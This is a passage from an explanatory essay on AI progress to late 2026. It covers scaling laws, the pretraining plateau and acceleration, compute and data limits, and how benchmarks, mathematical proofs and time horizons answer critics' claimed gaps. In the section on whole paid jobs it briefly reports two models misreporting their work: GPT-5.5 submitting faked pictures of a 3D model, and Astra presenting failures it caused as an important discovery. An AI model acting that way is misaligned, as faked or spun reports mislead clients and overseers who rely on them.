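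The bet runs until the end of 2029 unless a machine passes the test earlier. Jones and Bergen's result makes Kurzweil's side look much better than it did in 2002, but their conversations lasted only five minutes. The bet's two-hour interviews give a judge time to ask about the witness's childhood, return to it an hour later and see whether the answers agree.

### What scaling laws predict

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil could say how much better a program would get with ten times the computing power, but researchers can for language models. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate".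 A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The average over a large text is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, its training data and the computing power they use. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such results. *Scaling Laws* explains that a company can train a series of small models, fit a curve, and use it to decide whether to spend a year of cluster time on a large one.

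The best-known formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two are the errors from limited model size and limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

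Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937. Each later row of the table multiplies both N and D by ten, which multiplies the computation by a hundred.

| Adjustable numbers | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 | |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.814 | 0.12 |
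| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.752 | 0.06 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.722 | 0.03 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation yields roughly half as much improvement as the one before. The typical probability the model assigns to the actual next token rises from 14 percent in the first row to 18 percent in the last, which uses a million times as much computation.

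The Chinchilla paper corrected Kaplan's advice, which put too much computing power into larger models and too little into data. In 2024 a team at Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla curve to the paper's own results and got different constants, including 1.82 for the first term. Companies also stopped following Chinchilla's recommended balance exactly, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run for millions of users. More importantly, a scaling law describes one way of training on one kind of data. A better method would follow a different curve, and the old law does not predict when someone will find one.

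The law also doesn't predict ability, since diminishing returns in loss don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in useful work. A tiny improvement at each step of a long job can make a difference that a client would notice. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time finishes 61 percent.

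Systems with the same loss can also have very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. The difference came largely from a later stage of training that loss does not measure.

### The plateau of 2024 and 2025

That later stage became important while many people thought AI was slowing down. In the first stage, which developers call pretraining, a model learns to predict text. By late 2024, larger models were reportedly improving less than their makers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that December that pretraining as people knew it would end, because "we have but one internet". Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall"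 and that the major companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI then released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, and many users found it expensive and only slightly better. Most AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey by their professional association, the AAAI, doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

The main alternative was reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). A model attempts a problem many times, writing out its working, and a program checks the answers. The training software then adjusts the model to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model also writes more working for hard questions, producing thousands of tokens before it answers. Companies could therefore improve answers by using more computing power after training as well as during it.

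Ability grew faster after that. Epoch AI found that the speed-up roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. But one of its measures showed no speed-up. That measure used WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. If so, reasoning training improved the skills it targeted more than it improved general ability.

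Records that OpenAI later published show that the pessimists were partly right about pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than that of GPT-4, from almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from training after pretraining and from reasoning, so it was a mistake to infer from flat pretraining that AI had stalled.

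There is also good evidence against a general wall. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, so making the model larger worked, even if customers did not think the result was worth the price. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss of Anthropic's models also kept falling through the same years. Raschka thinks pretraining never stopped improving but was boring, so people paid attention to reasoning. That seems right for the field as a whole, though it understates how little OpenAI's main models improved from pretraining.

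### The 2026 acceleration

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its record of the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict, and that companies should therefore track loss and use it in shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

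| | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is easier to predict than ordinary text. But they do show how hard it is to infer a model's abilities from its loss, since nobody could have told from a rise from 40 to 47 percent that the later model would do important mathematics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

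*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If computing power had grown steadily and methods had stayed the same, the scaling laws would have implied a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. According to Techkoll, METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. The sample of code is small, and according to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The record Anthropic published on December 4 makes that less likely, because loss there also seems to have fallen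 faster in 2026, though less clearly.

Techkoll also reports that two indexes of AI ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. METR's researchers have proposed, as one explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra thinking, which loss does not capture. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the same Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, and that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss (Kaplan, 2026). Loss can therefore stay flat for a long period during rapid progress, and a steep fall in loss may overstate progress.

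The acceleration may also be partly catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once, and trained on computing power it had not been able to use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described one model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent rate. Extending METR's two lines from late 2022 to November 2026 gives an average fall of about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

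Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of rate. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent rate, a little over a year at the average, and almost three years at the old rate. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Those advances would keep the loss falling quickly, but nine months of fast progress at one company is not much evidence that they will come.

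### More hardware or better methods

If most of the recent gains came from more hardware, they will slow when the money or electricity runs short, but gains from better methods could continue on the same machines. OpenAI's chart does not separate the two causes, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show how far each model improved on the previous curve.

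In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that, thanks to better methods, the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. They still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the overall improvement to more computation. Those figures may not apply to 2026, when OpenAI was using up a backlog of research.

Even with full data, the split between hardware and algorithms would depend partly on which is counted first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If a company moves from the small run with the old design to the large run with the new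 one, the total gain is equivalent to 400,000 times as much computation. Counting the hardware first gives a factor of 100,000 for hardware and 4 for the design, while counting the design first gives 1.1 for the design and about 364,000 for hardware.

So a company with better methods still needs the hardware. Computing power isn't enough on its own either. Roadrunner had plenty by Moravec's standard, but nobody could have trained GPT-4 on it with the methods of 2008.

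### How far computing power can grow

The last row of the Chinchilla table shows how much computation progress through hardware alone would require. The cluster of 600,000 Ironwood chips, running at 40 percent of its top speed, performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second. It could finish the 5.9 × 10²⁷ operations of the third row in about two months, but the 5.9 × 10²⁹ operations of the last row would take it 17 years.

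To do that run in four months, a company would need about fifty such clusters. Google says 9,216 Ironwood chips draw nearly 10 megawatts. At that rate, one cluster needs around 650 megawatts and fifty need about 33 gigawatts, roughly Britain's average electricity use. Newer chips will do more computation per watt, but on Chinchilla's curve the run would lower the loss by only 0.03.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the electricity supply would limit training runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It expected the chip supply to allow a run a few times larger.

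Data may run short sooner. Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The third row of the table requires almost half of that stock, and the last row requires more than four times the whole stock. Developers can repeat text, add images and video, or have models write new material. Reasoning training also produces its own data, as long as a program can check the answers. A program can easily check a proof or a piece of code, but checking whether a couple will enjoy living in a house is much harder.

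Money is probably the firmest limit. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, the cost would be about $14 billion in 2030 and over a trillion in 2035. If AI revenue does not keep up, companies will not spend that much on one model, and the growth in computing power will probably slow by the early 2030s.

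A slowdown would not set a permanent limit, because chips would keep improving and researchers would keep looking for better methods. The brain also shows that human-level ability does not physically require a power station's output. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, it uses about a twelfth of the power that Ironwood chips would need to perform the same number of operations, and it learns a language from far less text than any model has needed.

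## Abilities that learning machines were said to lack, 2018 to 2026

More computing power helps only if training can turn it into the abilities that machines still lack, and critics thought training could not produce several of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus published an influential list in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that neural networks need so many examples because they mostly interpolate, meaning that they can handle new cases that fall between the ones they have seen but fail on cases outside that range.

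### Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Since the 1990s Marcus had illustrated this with a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. Suppose it is trained only on even numbers, such as 0110 and 1010. The last digit is always 0, so the network can learn to put 0 there whatever the input is. Given 1111, it then outputs 1110. Most people who see the same examples assume the rule is to copy every digit. Marcus thought networks would need built-in machinery for applying a rule to any symbol.

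In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test of this kind of generalization, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so practice on old ones helps little. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how many it already has.

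| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | GPT-3: 0% (2020) | OpenAI's o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles, often combining several rules | All models: under 5% (March 2025) | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | GPT-5.5: 0.43% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |

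Making language models bigger did not solve even the first version. As late as March 2026, models that had to answer without reasoning first still did poorly on it. Training models to reason improved the results, so Marcus was right about the networks of 2018 but not about neural networks in general.

In the third version, players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of games played by two models from earlier in 2026. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked.

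ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a much better player. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented as it played. It scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's own software also preserved its earlier reasoning. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Marcus had wanted engineers to build symbol manipulation into networks, but Astra seems to have learned it in training.

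The early and late scores are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scoring originally compared models with the second-best human player on each level, which rewarded lucky runs, and now compares them with more typical human play. This easier comparison raises scores somewhat but is unlikely to explain much of a rise from under 1 percent.

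According to The Decoder, Chollet saw only two possible positions on ARC-AGI-3. Either AGI is possible and will eventually solve the games, because ordinary people can, or AI is an automation tool that will always need a person's help with every new task. Astra's result is strong evidence against the second position as Chollet stated it. But the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike a client's request to an architect for "a bit more light".

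### Exact reasoning over many steps

In June 2025 researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail when a problem gets long enough. One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

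The models did well at the Tower of Hanoi with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, even though they had room for more. Telling them the method did not help. Their ability also varied between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about five in a river-crossing puzzle.

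Alex Lawsen, who works on AI policy, replied within days that some of the failures were the experimenters' fault. Writing out every move for the tallest towers would have exceeded the models' output limits, and some of the river puzzles had no solution. The models could also write a short program that produced all the moves for 15 disks. Another team repeated the experiment with these problems corrected. The models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travelers but still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which supported part of Apple's result.

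Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already suggested a general reason for such failures. If a model makes a fatal mistake with probability *e* at each step, its probability of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A model that is right at 99.9 percent of steps would finish the ten-disk puzzle in about 36 percent of attempts and almost never finish a 15-disk one.

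This assumes that nothing catches a mistake before it does damage. If five copies of the model vote on every move and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong only about once in 100 million moves. In November 2025 researchers at the company Cognizant used a similar voting method with a small, cheap model, and had each copy work out only one move. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

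That result shows that unreliable steps can add up to reliable long reasoning, as long as something checks them. But people had divided up the puzzle in advance and supplied the method, so the result is not evidence that the model could have organized the work itself.

### Meaning without contact with the world

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, without ever seeing the things they describe. Then it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't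 know what to say.

Like Searle's Chinese room, Bender and Koller's octopus argument is partly about what understanding is, which no test can settle. But they also predicted a failure, and that prediction has not held up. When they gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it produced nonsense, but current models give sensible advice. The octopus had overheard only two people, while these models have learned from trillions of words, including many about bears. Many models have also trained on pictures, so they no longer learn from text alone.

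Training on symbols can also give a network something like a picture of what the symbols describe. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It was never shown a board, but the researchers could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change the contents of a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

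Such internal models can still be badly wrong. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns that New York taxis had taken. Its directions were nearly 100 percent accurate, but the street map implied by its answers contained many impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 percent. A system can do well on familiar questions with a false model of the world, as GPT-5.5 did within the ARC games.

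LeCun thinks language is too poor a source for AI to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry around 2 million bytes per second, so the child has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that AI needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of its actions, and that it should learn this mainly from video.

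Meta built a system along these lines, called V-JEPA 2, and trained it on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot arm recordings. After this training, it could make an arm pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, succeeding 65 to 80 percent of the time. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company to develop world models.

For work done in words and code, the evidence is now strongly against the view that language models are a dead end. Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behave and used what it learned to plan, which is much of what LeCun wants a world model to do. But the games were played on a grid of colored squares, which is far simpler than a kitchen, and LeCun may still be right that physical work needs a different kind of training.

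### Whether high scores measure ability

Rising scores don't fully rule out that trained networks only rearrange what people have written, because a model may have seen the answers. For example, models could at first solve less than 2 percent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The problems were unpublished, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of them. OpenAI agreed not to train on them, but outsiders cannot check whether it kept that agreement.

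A benchmark is contaminated when its answers leak into a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI found both contamination and faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes the audit. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including automatic tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

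OpenAI looked only at problems that the model had trouble with, and the 59.4 percent is a share of those. It comes to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, though the audit may have missed others. Contamination makes models look better than they are, while tests that reject correct answers make them look worse.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark meant to resist contamination. They acknowledge that Pro's problems are also longer and harder. Scores on Pro later rose, with Anthropic reporting 78 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. They fairly conclude that contamination can rarely be ruled out, which is a good reason not to rely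 much on any single score.

This objection largely doesn't apply to open problems. If nobody has solved a problem, the solution can't be in the training data, and there is no answer key that could be wrong. In mathematics, a computer can also check the result. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

### Original insight

One of these concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 a system built by OpenAI proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti as it speeds up. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and had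 a proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem and asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. When some agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff shared that solution with the other agents and moved more agents to the main problem from other work. They also used an AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The staff did a good deal of management, but OpenAI does not describe anyone supplying the mathematical idea.

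The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that nobody has to take the company's word for it, because anyone can run the Lean proof. The proof concerns a fluid at rest that a smooth outside force sets in motion. This satisfies one of the official versions of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problem, but it does not settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force. The institute has not awarded the prize. Its rules require publication and a two-year wait, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

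Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also describes a dispute over credit. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing a rumor about work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who turned out to have solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw this work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. Even when a problem is open, a model could therefore have learned from private notes on it. Any such data probably made little difference in this case, because OpenAI's system proved different results.

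In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude did not find the proof alone, but a person could not have finished it in the same way.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long. Reading it at five seconds a line would take almost three years without a break. Reviewers didn't have to read it all, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. They had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions, and then run the checker. Lean's community did this in several independent ways and certified the proof the next day. A version of 76,000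 lines followed within a week. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions, along with a more general theorem that the proof also establishes.

The proof is a counterexample to LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors. A system that made one uncorrected mistake per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of writing 17 million correct lines, but Claude could do it because Lean rejected its mistakes.

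These proofs seem to require original insight, if any mathematics does. A critic could still say that people chose both problems, and that choosing a good problem is part of a mathematician's talent. Both had been famous for generations, so they are poor evidence about whether AI can recognize an important question that nobody has asked.

### Long projects

METR measures how long a project AI can handle by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

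1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed is the length of the task. Where nobody has measured a time, METR estimates one.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

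The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
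| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (measured in November 2026) | About a working week |

The latest figure comes from METR's update of the measure, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

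The individual time horizon estimates are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that errors in these human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

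Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, a constant doubling time understates how much harder the recent progress was.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is not reliability. If *b* is 1 in the formula, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A client would not hire an architect whose plans were unusable one time in five. However, the 99 percent horizon grows in proportion to the 50 percent horizon under the same formula, so reliability should also improve if the shape of the curve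 stays the same.

A more serious limitation is that a program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. In the November update, METR added tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test of AI for its own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

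METR has seen similar weaknesses in individual models. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Whole paid jobs

Companies' own records give much shorter horizons than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares them at a success rate of 80 percent. OpenAI's internal data give a horizon of about 16 minutes, while extrapolating from METR's data gives about nine hours, 33 times as long. For Google, the figures are about 9 minutes and about six hours, a ratio of 41.

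The comparison is not quite fair, because Naam did not use horizons that METR had measured for these models, and employees may hand the AI their most awkward problems. But METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work. They suit a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowing what colleagues have done.

Results also vary greatly by task within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

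In July 2026, Fable 5 did acceptable work on only about 16 percent of the freelance commissions in the Remote Labor Index. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, within the range of METR's time horizons for that year's models. But 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) says that length is a poor guide to the difficulty of these projects. Many of them involve design, video or three-dimensional models, where AI has had less practice than in programming.

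Part of the improvement since 2025 came from a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, which makes its lead over them look larger than it was.

AI was much worse at the final judging. Automatic judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software.

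*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A later comparison, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newest models did not meet the standard for employees either.

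For now, a person still has to judge and correct most of this work, so the machine remains an assistant. The exception is a simple chart-making task. Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed it from the test and partly automated it. If quality keeps rising, AI could become good enough at more tasks just as abruptly, after years of falling slightly short.

### Learning on the job

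The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the biggest obstacle was that language models don't improve with experience as employees do. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and giving the next one written notes, which wouldn't be enough for anyone to learn to play well.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory because a model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training. A developer could keep adjusting them, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Models instead rely on notes, saved files and whatever text they can take in at once.

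With this workaround, Astra mastered ARC games that it had never seen, without any change to its adjustable numbers. This shows that it could learn from experience very well, at least within a single task. It scored far higher when software preserved its earlier reasoning than when it had to rely on its own notes.

Learning the habits of a workplace seems harder. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and asked it to design a chart. Its chart was too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer's was clean and simple. More generally, the models did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples than when they had a clear definition of the task. This resembles Marcus's 2018 complaint and the Dreyfus brothers' doubt that networks would share people's sense of what is reasonable.

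Companies partly compensate by releasing new models every few months, and every copy of a model benefits at once from its training. But a new release still lacks the details of individual cases, such as why a couple moved their staircase in March.

### Physical skill

Robots have improved most at moving around, which Moravec thought would be especially hard. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot made by the phone company Honor ran the distance in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than any person has.

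Robots' hands are much further behind human ability than their legs are. In January 2026 the American company Figure showed a film of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher by itself in about four minutes, but the film doesn't show how often the robot fails. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that robots succeeded at only 12 percent of household tasks. On that evidence, no robot was close to passing Marcus's test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen.

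A robot working in kitchens faces more variation than one running on roads, and there are no trillions of recorded hand movements for it to learn from. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings because it had already learned a good deal from video, which suggests that the shortage of data may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Still, it succeeded only 65 to 80 percent of the time at moving objects around a table, and plumbing is much harder.

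### Closed, narrowed and open gaps

| Claimed gap | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Closed for puzzles and games with fixed rules |
| Exact reasoning over many steps | Closed where something checks the steps |
| Using language sensibly without a body | Closed for most written work |
| Original insight | Closed for solving problems in mathematics, but not shown for choosing them |
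| Long projects | Narrowed: about a week for checkable software tasks, but few whole commissions |
| Learning on the job | Narrowed within a task, open over months of work |
| Physical skill | Narrowed for running, open for most work with the hands |

The gaps that have closed are mostly in work where a computer can check an attempt immediately. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which allow these checks and which developers had targeted. An architect, by contrast, may wait two years to learn whether a family likes living in a house, and by then it is hard to tell which of the many design decisions was responsible.

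## Attempted proofs that human-level AI is impossible, 2019 to 2026

A claim that machines lack some ability fails if a later machine acquires it, but a proof that human-level AI is impossible would not have that weakness. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, believe they have such a proof. So do the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues, who use quite different mathematics. Neither proof relies on Gödel's theorem or assumes that the mind is more than physical.

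### Modeling a conversation

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, started from conversation:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation.
2. Every computer program implements a mathematical model, so no program can converse as people do.
3. A machine without that ability does not have AGI.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

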